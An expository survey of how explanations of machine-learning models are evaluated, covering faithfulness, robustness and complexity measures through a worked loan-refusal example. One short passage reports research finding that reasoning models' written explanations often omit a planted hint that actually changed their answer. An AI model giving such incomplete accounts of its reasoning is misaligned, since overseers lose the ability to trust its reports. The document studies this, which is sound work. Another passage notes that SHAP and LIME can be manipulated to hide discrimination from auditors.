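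OpenXAI, the toolkit from Agarwal and colleagues, has a similar pair of metrics that use random noise instead of deletion. The prediction gap on important features is the average size of the change in output after adding noise to the k features that the explanation ranks highest. The prediction gap on unimportant features is the same quantity with noise added to all the others. A faithful explanation should have a large gap on important features and a small one on unimportant features. The toolkit computes both gaps for a range of k and reports the area under each curve.

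The table sorts the measures by the error they mainly detect: an explanation naming what doesn't matter or leaving out what does. It follows Subhash and colleagues for the measures they cover.

| Measure | Change to the input | Good result | Error it mainly detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named features | Large fall | Naming what doesn't matter |
| Prediction gap, important features | Add noise to the top features | Large change | Naming what doesn't matter |
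| Sufficiency | Keep only the named features | Small fall | Leaving out what matters |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Add noise to the other features | Small change | Leaving out what matters |
| Infidelity | Any chosen perturbations | Small error | Both |
| Faithfulness correlation | Set groups of features to the reference | High correlation | Both, apart from errors of scale |

The sorting is only approximate. DeYoung and colleagues describe comprehensiveness as a check on whether the explanation selected all the features needed for the prediction, which is the opposite of the survey's reading. Both readings are partly right. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or a fraud record, and an applicant has both. An explanation that includes only the bankruptcy gets a comprehensiveness of zero, because the bank would still refuse the applicant without it. The bankruptcy is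 relevant, but the explanation scores badly because it omits the fraud record.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also favor long lists of features. An explanation that names every feature scores perfectly on sufficiency and usually very well on comprehensiveness, so only explanations of the same length can be compared fairly. When the length is fixed, including a useless feature can mean leaving out a useful one.

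### Two reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, work through a case where the choice of measure would affect what a person is told. US lenders that refuse credit must send a notice with the principal reasons. Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

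1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose an approved applicant as the reference.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors.
4. Put the factors with the largest shares in the notice.

In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, the score is the log-odds that the applicant will default, so a higher score is worse. A short credit history and high utilization (use of a large part of the available credit) together add 4 to the score, but either one alone adds nothing. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. The applicant has all four problems, so the score is 9.5 above the reference.

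In half of the orders that the Shapley calculation averages over, short history comes after high utilization and gets the whole 4. In the other half it gets nothing, so its share is 2. High utilization also gets 2, delinquency gets 3 and inquiries get 2.5. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore list delinquency and inquiries.

However, correcting the utilization alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors would. Shanklin and colleagues note that if the utilization figure was an error in the record, this notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

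Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank whole notices differently in this example. Correcting delinquency and inquiries lowers the score by 5.5. Correcting delinquency and utilization lowers it by 7, because correcting utilization also removes the joint effect. The second pair is therefore the better explanation by comprehensiveness. The first pair is better by sufficiency, because an applicant whose only problems were delinquency and inquiries would keep 5.5 of the 9.5 points. An applicant whose only problems were delinquency and high utilization would keep just 3, since high utilization has no effect without a short history.

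| Factors in the notice | Sum of Shapley shares | Fall when both are corrected | Score when only these remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency, high utilization | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Short history, high utilization | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The original measures use probabilities instead of log-odds, but this doesn't affect the order, because a higher log-odds always means a higher probability.

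The last row shows a problem with ranking factors by their separate effects. Short history and high utilization have the largest individual effects, 4 points each, but correcting both lowers the score by only 4, the smallest fall in the table, because the same 4 points are counted twice. Separate effects also fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor's separate effect includes it. Nair and colleagues chose Shapley values partly because these avoid double counting.

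The difference between the first two notices could decide whether the applicant gets a loan. Suppose the bank approves people who score up to 3 above the reference. An applicant who fixes both problems in the first notice still scores 4, and the bank refuses again. Fixing the problems in the second notice lowers the score to 2.5, and the bank approves. Comprehensiveness seems the better guide here for someone who wants to know what to fix. Sufficiency is more relevant to whether the stated reasons are serious enough to support a refusal by themselves. The first notice passes by that standard because its score of 5.5 is well above the limit, while the second narrowly fails with a score of exactly 3.

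The disagreement comes entirely from the joint effect. In a sum like the loan model, removing the named features subtracts the same amount that they contribute alone, so the two measures always agree on the log-odds scale. They can disagree only when features interact, as they do in most models complicated enough to need a post-hoc explanation.

### How far the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues also proved that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree. They compared three attributions of the same output from a model with four on-off features and a top score of 20. The first attribution predicted the effect of each feature exactly, so its infidelity was 0, against 25.5 and 28 for the others. The second was best on sufficiency, because the model's score fell by 13 points when only the attribution's top two features were kept, against 19 and 14 for the others.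 The third was best on comprehensiveness, with a fall of 19 points against 14 and 15. Switching on a feature never lowers this model's score, so the disagreement doesn't depend on strange behaviour in the model.

A constructed example shows that disagreement is possible, but not how common it is. The experiments that Shanklin and colleagues review suggest that it matters in practice. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues used reliability tests from psychology and found that measures for image explanations did not all measure the same thing. In 2025, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues judged some of the measures too unreliable for real use, and Azzolin and colleagues questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for some models that process networks of connected items.

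Comparing explanations with a known correct answer can still mislead if that answer is of the wrong kind. OpenXAI treats the coefficients of a logistic regression as the correct explanation of every prediction. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) objects that these coefficients are the same for everyone. It shows, using OpenXAI's own code and the COMPAS data, that LIME and gradients gave each feature the same importance for every person, whatever that person's values were. These methods score better than SHAP in the published benchmark, although they can't explain what was different about an individual case.

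For example, if we take the loan model's coefficients as the correct explanation, the applicant's true contribution of −2 for income has the wrong sign. Rates and contributions are both true of the model, but they measure different things, so a benchmark that accepts only one will score the other lower. This weakens OpenXAI's evidence that SmoothGrad is almost perfectly faithful on such models, since SmoothGrad, like the coefficients, gives rates.

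### The problem of unrealistic inputs

Most of these tests run the model on inputs it would never receive in practice. Deleting half the words of a review leaves gibberish, and a model's confidence may fall because the text is strange rather than because the deleted words mattered. Several groups have found that this affects the results of faithfulness tests. It also affects the methods being tested, since LIME and SHAP also rely on altered inputs. Subhash and colleagues describe 2019 work by Slack and colleagues showing that a suitable choice of altered inputs can make both methods omit important features at a very high rate. An auditor could then miss discrimination.

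One remedy is to remove the features from the whole dataset and retrain the model, so that the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues based their ROAR benchmark on this idea. But retraining produces a different model, which may rely on features that the old one ignored. The result measures how much useful information the removed features carry, which isn't quite what a person affected by the old model wants to know.

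Testing only realistic inputs has a drawback too, as Rudin's example of race shows. If race and criminal history were perfectly correlated in the data, a model that used only race and a model that used only criminal history could give identical predictions for every real person. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change race while keeping criminal history fixed, which creates a kind of person who doesn't appear in the data. That test would disprove the surrogate's claim about race, because changing race doesn't affect the output of a model that ignores it.

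Günther and colleagues prove that explanations from the common version of SHAP can be manipulated when two features are always equal. This version fills in absent features independently of the others, so its explanations depend partly on the model's output for combinations that never occur. Someone can alter the model's behaviour on those combinations and get almost any explanation without changing a single real prediction. Unrealistic inputs are necessary for finding out which of the two features the model uses, but an explanation built on them may reveal nothing about the decisions the model makes in practice.

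### What an attribution can reveal about a model

Even an attribution that passes every test may not support the conclusions people draw from it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, considers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the change in output, and linear if the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. The paper proves that, for a sufficiently flexible class of models, any attribution value for a feature is compatible with any model behaviour near the input.

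Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0 at the reference value of 0 and 1 at the applicant's value of 2. Completeness requires the feature's contribution to be 1. But the output may have climbed steadily and still be rising at 2, or it may have peaked at an output of 1.5 and be falling at 2. The applicant gets the same number in both cases but needs opposite advice about whether to raise or lower the feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* concludes that a test that uses only the attribution can do no better than random guessing at such questions.

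In both cases, the attribution correctly describes the difference between the applicant and the reference. People go wrong when they read it as a prediction of what would happen if the applicant changed slightly. They could avoid this mistake by running the model with the changed value, which is easy for the bank but usually impossible for the applicant.

The theorem assumes models whose outputs can bend many times. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions with one number per feature also fail for very simple functions if there is a single group of correlated features. As a partial solution, it proposes scoring groups of features instead. This would help with the credit notice, where an attribution that could score pairs would give 4 to "short history with high utilization" and put it ahead of delinquency.

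Günther and colleagues ask how much anyone learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. They start with the models the reader considers possible. The prediction rules some of these out, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if there is a nonzero probability that it narrows the possible predictions on a random sample of other cases.

If the reader knows that the model is linear, the gradient is very informative, because together with the prediction it determines the whole model. If the model may also have tiny wiggles, too small to affect any prediction noticeably, the gradient could be anything at a given point and reveals nothing. The authors prove similar results for other methods:

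- Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative if the gradient is bounded and can't change too fast.
- SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative if the depth has a known limit.
- Anchors, which are rules such as "if income is below this level, the model nearly always declines", are uninformative for unlimited trees unless the rule holds without exception.
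- A counterfactual, a case with the opposite decision, is informative if it is the nearest such case. An arbitrary one is uninformative for continuous functions in general, but informative for functions that can't change too fast.

The proof for trees shows that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can therefore give any predictions to a finite sample of other people without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

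These results concern what a reader can conclude without further knowledge, so an "uninformative" explanation may still be correct. A bank could supply some of the missing knowledge by publishing the maximum depth of its trees, and Günther and colleagues recommend adding such information, for example about how stable the model is. The positive results are also weak, because an explanation counts as informative if it rules out anything at all. For trees of depth 10, the proof uses a sample of more than a thousand cases, and an explanation that rules something out only at that scale may be of little use to an applicant. The theorems give Rudin some support, since local explanations come with guarantees mainly when the model is already fairly simple. They don't show that explanations of the models banks use are worthless.

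### Choosing a measure to suit the use

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a single requirement even when its measures disagree, but that it is incomplete until somebody decides how to use the explanation. Every measure they examine tests whether a claim about the model's behaviour is correct, but an explanation doesn't state a precise claim. "Delinquency and inquiries" might mean that the refusal depended on these factors or that they were enough to justify it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, so a notice can pass one test and fail the other without contradiction.

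Eight measures can be written in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. The measures differ in these choices, so each defines a different quantity, and more data or a better estimate would not remove the disagreement.

The intended use of the credit notice settles some of the choices. The notice explains why the bank refused when it might have approved, and it should help people see where they fell short, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference applicant close to the approval threshold. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this, but their illustration uses a very favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature. The intended use doesn't settle how to treat joint effects, and Shanklin and colleagues leave that question open. Shapley shares avoid double counting,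 but the aim of helping applicants find errors is a reason to favour factors whose correction would make a large difference.

This is a better response to the disagreement than giving up on faithfulness, and the loan model shows that the choice has limits. The false list is not a good account of the applicant's score on any sensible reading, even though a badly chosen test can give it a perfect mark. But the argument also lets lenders choose whichever measure gives their explanations the best scores. Shanklin and colleagues ask evaluators to report their choices and explain them. That would help most if evaluators had to commit to the choices before seeing the scores.

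### Explanations that language models write

The same problem is more acute when a language model explains its own answer, because the explanation is so fluent. Jacovi and Goldberg warned in 2020 about systems that learn to write explanations from human-written examples. Such training makes the text plausible but does not guarantee that it is faithful.

Researchers can test a model's written explanation by changing the question and checking whether the explanation mentions the change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours one option, and looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. The hint must have mattered in those cases, so a faithful explanation would mention it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint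 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39 percent of the time.

Both models are now old, and the test detects only one of the two errors. It can show that an explanation left out something important, but it can't show whether an explanation that mentions the hint also gives reasons that played no part in the answer.

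## The case for robustness as a requirement of its own

An explanation can be accurate for one case and still mislead people who apply it to another. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) ask that similar inputs get similar explanations. They argue that an explanation meant to hold around a point should stay roughly constant around it. Someone who uses a simple explanation to predict what a complex model will do in nearby cases can safely rely on the prediction only if the explanation still applies there. Yeh and colleagues add that people may distrust a method whose explanations change when the input hardly does.

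Suppose the bank replaces its loan formula with fixed penalties. It deducts 1 point for income below the reference, 1 for debt above the reference, 1 more for having both problems, and 1.5 for group membership. The applicant from the loan example loses 4.5 points. An explanation method could remove the causes of these penalties one at a time and record how many points each removal restores. If it removes low income first, it reports losses of 2 for income, 1 for debt and 1.5 for group. If it removes high debt first, it reports 1 for income, 2 for debt and 1.5 for group. Both lists are defensible because each correctly gives the points restored in one possible order of removal.

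The method becomes inconsistent if it uses the first order for this applicant and the second for somebody whose income is 0.01 lower. The model treats the two people identically, but one learns that income is the main problem and the other that debt is. If the second person relied on the first person's list, they would expect paying off the debt to restore 1 point, when it would restore 2. Each list would pass a test that removed the problems in the method's own order, so the inconsistency is visible only when the lists are compared. SHAP avoids it here by averaging over the orders, which gives both people 1.5 for each item.

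Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not run an experiment to check whether readers carry explanations over in this way, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) also assumes that they do.

### Four measures

The usual measures all compare the explanation E(x) for an input x with the explanations for its neighbours x′, the inputs within a chosen distance of x. The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the length of a list of numbers, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. The last column of the table assumes that the applicant has 100 neighbours and that only the one with the slightly lower income gets the second list.

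| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum sensitivity | max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ | 1.41 |
| Local stability | max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖ | 141 |
| Average sensitivity | average ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ | 0.014 |
| Relative stability | max ‖(E(x′) − E(x)) / E(x)‖ / ‖(x′ − x) / x‖ | 112 |

The lists (2, 1, 1.5) and (1, 2, 1.5) differ by 1, 1 and 0, so the distance between them is √2, or about 1.41. This distance is the maximum sensitivity, the measure Yeh and colleagues propose. It does not depend on how far apart the inputs are within the neighbourhood, so a change of 1.41 counts the same whether two people are nearly identical or as different as the neighbourhood allows.

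Local stability, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, divides the change in the explanation by the distance between the inputs. Despite the name, a high value means an unstable explanation. Mathematicians call this ratio a local Lipschitz estimate. In the original loan formula, the contributions change by 0.02 when income changes by 0.01, so the ratio is 2. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use the ratio only to compare methods. A drawback is that the ratio has no upper limit where an explanation jumps. If the neighbour's income were 0.0001 lower, the ratio would be about 14,100, although the two lists would be the same as before. Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity partly because it stays finite whenever the attributions do, and because random sampling can estimate it reliably.

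Both measures depend entirely on the worst neighbour. Bhatt and colleagues also define an average, which is easier to estimate and less affected by a few odd cases. But the average can hide those cases, as the 0.014 in the table does. Bhatt and colleagues count only neighbours for which the model gives the same output, so a method isn't penalised for changing its explanation when the output changes.

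Doubling every attribution would double all three of these values, so they can't fairly compare methods whose attributions are on different scales. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses percentage changes instead. In the example, the attribution for income falls by 50 percent and the one for debt rises by 100 percent, while the applicant's income changes by 1 percent. But percentages exaggerate changes in small numbers. An attribution that goes from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as one that goes from 1 to 2, and the percentage change is undefined when the original attribution is zero.

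All four measures share the flaw noted earlier, that giving everybody the same list earns a perfect score.

"Stability" also has an unrelated meaning. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines an explanation as a set of features and calls it stable if the model's prediction rarely changes when a few more features are added. In one of its examples, LIME and SHAP select largely the same parts of an image but have very different stability rates. This property is closer to sufficiency than to robustness.

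### Unstable explanations and unstable models

In the penalty example, the model is stable and the method is at fault. In other cases, a correct explanation has to change between similar inputs. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree that first checks whether one feature is above or below a threshold, then follows one of two branches that may use completely different features. If the threshold is 3, two people with values of 2.99 and 3.01 need different explanations, even if they are otherwise similar. A method that gave them the same list of features would score well for robustness, but the list would be wrong for at least one of them.

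Subhash and colleagues distinguish the sensitivity of the explanation from the sensitivity of the model. Agarwal and colleagues build this distinction into their measure. One version divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal representation of the input, and another divides it by the change in the model's raw output. Their example is a small neural network that assigned a point and all its neighbours to the same class, although its internal representations of some neighbours resembled those of the other class. They think the explanation should change in such a case, because the model behaves differently even though it predicts the same class.

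The version that uses raw output has a problem when the output doesn't change, as in the penalty example, because the formula then divides by a small number that the researcher picks in advance. The example scores 112 if that number is 0.01 and 1,118 if it is 0.001. The measure is therefore least informative when the output stays the same, which is also when the explanation method is most clearly at fault.

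Gradients can be correct but unstable. If a model's output is x + 0.001 × sin(1000x), the output is never more than 0.001 away from x, but the gradient falls from 2 to 0 as x goes from 0 to about 0.003. Both gradients are correct, but neither measures the effect of a larger change in x. Subhash and colleagues report that Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar cause of instability in image classifiers, where the gradient can change direction sharply between inputs that get the same output.

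The stability of gradients therefore depends a good deal on the model. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared two ordinary image classifiers with versions trained to withstand small changes to pixels. They added random noise to 1,735 photographs and compared the gradient maps from before and after. Measured by rank correlation, the two sets of maps were about 36 times as similar for the specially trained classifiers as for the ordinary ones. However, the specially trained classifiers were less accurate, scoring 51 and 56 percent on a standard test, compared with 69 and 76 percent for the ordinary ones. According to Subhash and colleagues, Tan and Tian proved in 2023 that robust models yield more robust explanations.

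In the opposite case, where the explanation is much more sensitive than the model, Yeh and colleagues proved that the explanation must have high infidelity somewhere in the neighbourhood. In the penalty example, the list (2, 1, 1.5) implies that removing the debt alone restores 1 point, but it actually restores 2. This result weakens the claim that robustness is a separate requirement, because a thorough enough test of faithfulness would have found the error. But such tests try only some of the possible changes, and applicants can't run them at all, whereas two applicants can compare their letters.

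Whether an explanation should be more stable than the model it explains depends on its purpose, according to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. Someone debugging a model wants to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise. Someone who wants to understand the thing being modelled, such as a disease, needs the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation should perhaps be more robust than the model. A refused loan applicant is closer to the first case. If the decision depended on a value of 2.99, the applicant needs to know that, even if 3.01 would have led to a different explanation.

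### Experiments with small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested LIME and SHAP on random forests, which combine many decision trees, trained on standard tabular datasets. For each case, they searched for the neighbour whose explanation differed most relative to its distance from that case, and they found nearly identical inputs with considerably different explanations. They also tested more methods on images. When they added random noise to a handwritten digit, the classifier's confidence barely changed, but some of the explanations, including LIME's, changed greatly. In another test, a classifier was 73.08 percent confident that a photograph showed a bull mastiff and 73.07 percent confident about a version that looked the same, yet the gradient maps were very different.

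Methods that alter the input, such as LIME, were generally less stable than gradient methods. The searches measure how much an explanation can change for the worst neighbouring input, but not how often it changes for an ordinary one. The test with random noise is better evidence of how often explanations change, because the noise was not chosen for its effect.

In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues studied shifts that add the same constant to the input without affecting the model's output. As Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report, most of the explanation methods for images gave different explanations after simple transformations like this. Other researchers have deliberately produced misleading explanations with image changes too small to see.

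Agarwal and colleagues compared the stability of six methods and a random control on data about credit, bail and income. They took 100 people from each dataset and made 50 slightly altered copies of each person's record. No method was completely stable. On neural networks, SmoothGrad was the most stable by the two measures that take account of the model, and across the datasets it beat the other methods by 12.7 percent on average. But in OpenXAI's tests on logistic regression, SmoothGrad was about as unstable as random numbers, so a ranking of methods from one kind of model may not hold for another.

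In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) audited explanations using data on malnutrition in Madagascar, with 253 records and 83 features. They altered each of 30 test cases ten times with random noise and scored the stability of the explanations from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change.

| Model | SHAP | LIME |
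|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.902 | 0.700 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.978 | 0.658 |
| Neural network | 0.694 | 0.738 |

SHAP's advantage on the tree models probably comes from an algorithm that calculates its values exactly for trees. On the neural network it has to estimate them by sampling, and the advantage disappears. The highest score in the table, 0.978, is partly an artefact, because SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero in some cases where XGBoost was nearly certain, and two lists of zeros are identical. Thirty cases are too few to rank the methods reliably, but they do show that a high score can include explanations that give no feature any importance.

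The definition of a small change also varies across these experiments. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), which proposes another measure, cites one definition that covers any similar cases and another that covers only changes to unimportant features. It also describes tests of SHAP that shuffle values, insert medians or add random noise. Ralinirina and colleagues concede that random noise may not resemble the changes that matter in practice, since a drought is not a random change in rainfall.

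### Settings and repeated runs

An explanation can also change when the model and the input stay the same, because most methods have settings that somebody must choose and several use random numbers. Bansal and colleagues changed one setting at a time on their 1,735 photographs and measured how similar the resulting maps were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Changing only LIME's random seed, the number that determines which parts of the image the method switches off, produced maps with average similarities of just 0.59 and 0.56 for the two ordinary classifiers. The explanations also varied in quality. Localization error, a measure of how badly the highlighted area matches the object in the photograph, averaged about 0.3 and typically varied by about 0.15 from seed to seed.

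Published benchmarks can easily miss how much individual explanations depend on the random seed, because they usually report an average over many images. Bansal and colleagues found that changing the seed hardly affected the average, since some explanations got better while others got worse. A stable average doesn't help a person who receives only one explanation, because it may be one that got worse.

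Other settings also mattered:

- Raising SmoothGrad's number of noisy copies from the default of 50 gave maps with similarities of 0.64 and 0.79 to the default map. For the specially trained classifiers, the figures were 0.96 and 0.98.
- The sliding-patch method covers one square of the image at a time and records how the output changes. When the square was much smaller than the object, covering it made little difference and the map came out blank. When it was much larger, the map exaggerated the object's size.
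- Making the square one pixel larger or smaller hardly changed the map, but localization error still varied by about 0.1.

Giving classifiers special training made their gradient maps more consistent, but it didn't reliably help LIME. Bansal and colleagues suspect this is because the classifiers had learned to withstand changes to single pixels, while LIME removes whole patches.

If the method's randomness makes two runs on the same applicant differ by 0.1, comparing neighbours 0.001 apart will give a ratio of about 100 even when their true explanations are identical. A researcher can avoid this by fixing the seed or averaging over many runs.

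The same difficulty affects other kinds of explanation. Some methods attribute a model's output to particular training examples. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) tests how much these methods' settings matter. Every comparison there uses 50 separately retrained models, which suggests how much computation it can take to choose good settings. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity down into separate concepts. In one case it cites, a concept for refusing requests that researchers had found using chat transcripts did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues argue that a method must find the same mechanism across runs and small changes, because otherwise its findings may be noise.

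One response is to withhold a decision when its explanation is unreliable. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, train a second model to spot poor explanations and pass those cases to a person. In tests on five datasets, they labelled an explanation as poor if it was in the least stable 10 percent, in the least faithful 10 percent, or implausible to a simulated expert. Their system had a 67 to 99 percent chance of ranking a good explanation above a poor one, depending on the dataset. Part of this success came from giving the system the stability and faithfulness scores that helped define the labels. The idea would still suit a bank, which could run its explanation method several times and send an application to a loan officer if the main reason kept changing.

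### Explanations that stay the same when the model changes

A method can also be too stable, which the random-weights test described earlier detects. In one version, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) randomized an image classifier's weights in 17 stages, starting at the output end.

Plain gradient maps changed when the network's trained weights were replaced with random ones, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses one of the network's last layers to mark broad regions of the image. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed nearly the same. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the resulting map by GradCAM's. A developer who used either method to look for a fault in the network would learn nothing about the fault. Of all the methods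 in the study, these two also produced the maps most similar to an edge detector's.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost almost all resemblance to the original as soon as the top layers were randomized. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the bird's shape remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless.

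Whether a method passes the randomization test can depend on how the researcher compares the maps. Yeh and colleagues randomized only the final layer of a network and compared the maps from before and after. For plain gradients, integrated gradients and the smoothed versions of both, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.18 when they kept the signs of the values, and between 0.57 and 0.62 when they ignored them. People often ignore signs when they display such maps, so the higher figures are probably closer to what a viewer would notice.

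*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises the more basic objection that the result depends on the images. One object often fills most of an ordinary photograph, so maps from very different networks may all highlight it. The study therefore used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and looked different for a random one, so the tests gave no reason to prefer plain gradients.

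The original finding still holds for the photographs that Adebayo and colleagues used. Guided backpropagation's explanations did not distinguish a trained network from a random one, and a user would need to know that. But a failure on one set of images doesn't prove that a method's explanations never depend on the model.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and reports that randomizing the weights changed the maps considerably. Passing the test is weak evidence by itself, however, because a method that produced new random numbers every time would pass too.

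## The case for low complexity

An explanation can be true and stable but still useless because it is too much to take in. Bhatt and colleagues argue this about attributions that give some weight to every feature. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) make the same point about rules in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, since a decision tree with 5,000 nodes is harder to follow than one with 5.

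### Effort and length

Researchers often support this argument with the psychologist George Miller's 1956 claim that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. But Miller also showed that counting items is not enough, because the load depends on what the reader already knows. The nine letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until the reader sees them as the three items CIA, FBI and NSA. This supports Subhash and colleagues' decision to define complexity as effort.

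In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) found that models of similar length can take clearly different amounts of effort to understand. They compared decision sets, in which each rule can be read by itself, with decision lists, in which "else if" connects the rules, so a rule applies only when none of the rules above it does. They trained one model of each kind on medical records, which gave a set of 12 rules and a list of 11. Then they showed one of the two models to each of 47 students on a data-mining course.

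| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions of a disease | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Correct answers to true-or-false questions | 97% | 82% |

Students who saw the list often forgot that a rule applied only if the earlier ones had failed. The list also left out two rare cancers, so the arrangement of the rules may not explain the whole difference in how well the students did. But they did worse with the model that had fewer rules, so the number of rules can't explain the difference.

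### Measures for feature attributions

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez use the simplest measure of an attribution's complexity, the number of features with a non-zero value. For the declined loan applicant, it is 3. The measure's weakness is that a contribution of 0.001 counts as much as a contribution of 2.

Bhatt and colleagues take the sizes of the contributions into account. They ignore the signs, divide each contribution by the total to get its share pᵢ, and calculate the entropy of the shares:

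complexity = − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one feature has the whole total and highest when all features have equal shares. The loan contributions have sizes of 2 for income, 1 for debt and 1.5 for group, so their shares are 0.44, 0.22 and 0.33. The entropy is 1.06, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three features. The table shows the effect of shortening the list by one item.

| List | Sizes | Entropy | Points of the score left out |
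|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | 2, 1, 1.5 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Without debt | 2, 1.5 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Without income | 1, 1.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Without group | 2, 1 | 0.64 | 1.5 |

By this measure, the best two-feature list omits group membership, the protected attribute, even though debt contributed less to the score. This is because the measure depends only on how unevenly the listed items divide their own total, and 2 to 1 is more uneven than 2 to 1.5. It does not reflect what is missing or whether the list is true. The false list of −3, −1.5 and 0 has the same 2-to-1 split between its nonzero items, so it also scores 0.64.

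Entropy and length can also rank lists differently. If one feature has 91 percent of the total and nine others have 1 percent each, the entropy is 0.50, so this ten-feature list counts as simpler than any two-feature list in the table. That is reasonable if the reader can ignore the nine small items, but not if the reader has to check each one. Subhash and colleagues call the measure computationally convenient and warn that it may not match how people think of complexity.

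Bhatt and colleagues use entropy to measure complexity when they combine the results of several explanation methods. If one method attributes a decision entirely to income and another attributes it entirely to debt, each list of attributions has an entropy of 0, but their average has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two features. They therefore propose search procedures for finding a compromise no more complex than any of the original lists. In this example, only a list with a single feature would qualify, so the reader would get a simple answer without learning that the methods had disagreed.

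Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez have a second measure, effective complexity, which does consider what a shorter list omits. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features that a researcher must hold fixed to keep the output close to the original while the other features vary:

k* = smallest k for which E[ loss(f(x), f(x with only the top k features fixed)) ] < ε

The researcher chooses the tolerance ε and the loss, which measures how much the output has changed. Suppose the loss is the change in the loan score, the tolerance is 0.6 points, and each feature left free is equally likely to have the applicant's value or the reference value.

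- With only income fixed, debt and group both vary, and the score moves by 1.25 points on average. This is too much.
- With income and group fixed, only debt varies, and the score moves by 0.5 points on average. This is within the tolerance, so the effective complexity is 2.
- The false list ranks debt above group. Fixing its top two features leaves group to vary, which moves the score by 0.75 points on average, so this list needs all three features.

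Here the measure penalises the list that leaves out group membership, but this result depends on the loss. If the researcher counts only changes in the decision, income alone is enough, because an applicant with this income scores −2 or lower in all of these cases and the bank declines. The explanation then leaves out group membership again. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez accept that an explanation with a low value loses some accuracy of detail. In return, it applies more widely, since "income was too low" is a sufficient reason for declining all of these applicants, whatever their group.

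### Measures for rule sets

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec measure a decision set by its number of rules, the number of conditions in each rule, and the overlap between rules, which is the set of cases that satisfy two rules at once. Suppose a surrogate for the loan model has these two rules:

- If income is below the reference and group is 1, decline.
- If debt is below the reference, approve.

The first rule has two conditions and the second has one. A member of group 1 with low income and low debt satisfies both rules, which give opposite answers. The reader then needs another rule to settle the conflict, so the researchers want as little overlap as possible.

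The rules in a decision list never overlap, because each rule applies only to cases that the earlier rules have not covered. To compare lists with sets fairly, Lakkaraju and colleagues add the conditions of all the earlier rules to the length of each rule in a list. By this count, rules in the medical models averaged 3.17 conditions in the decision set and 8.46 in the decision list. This measure agrees with the students' results, but the number of rules does not.

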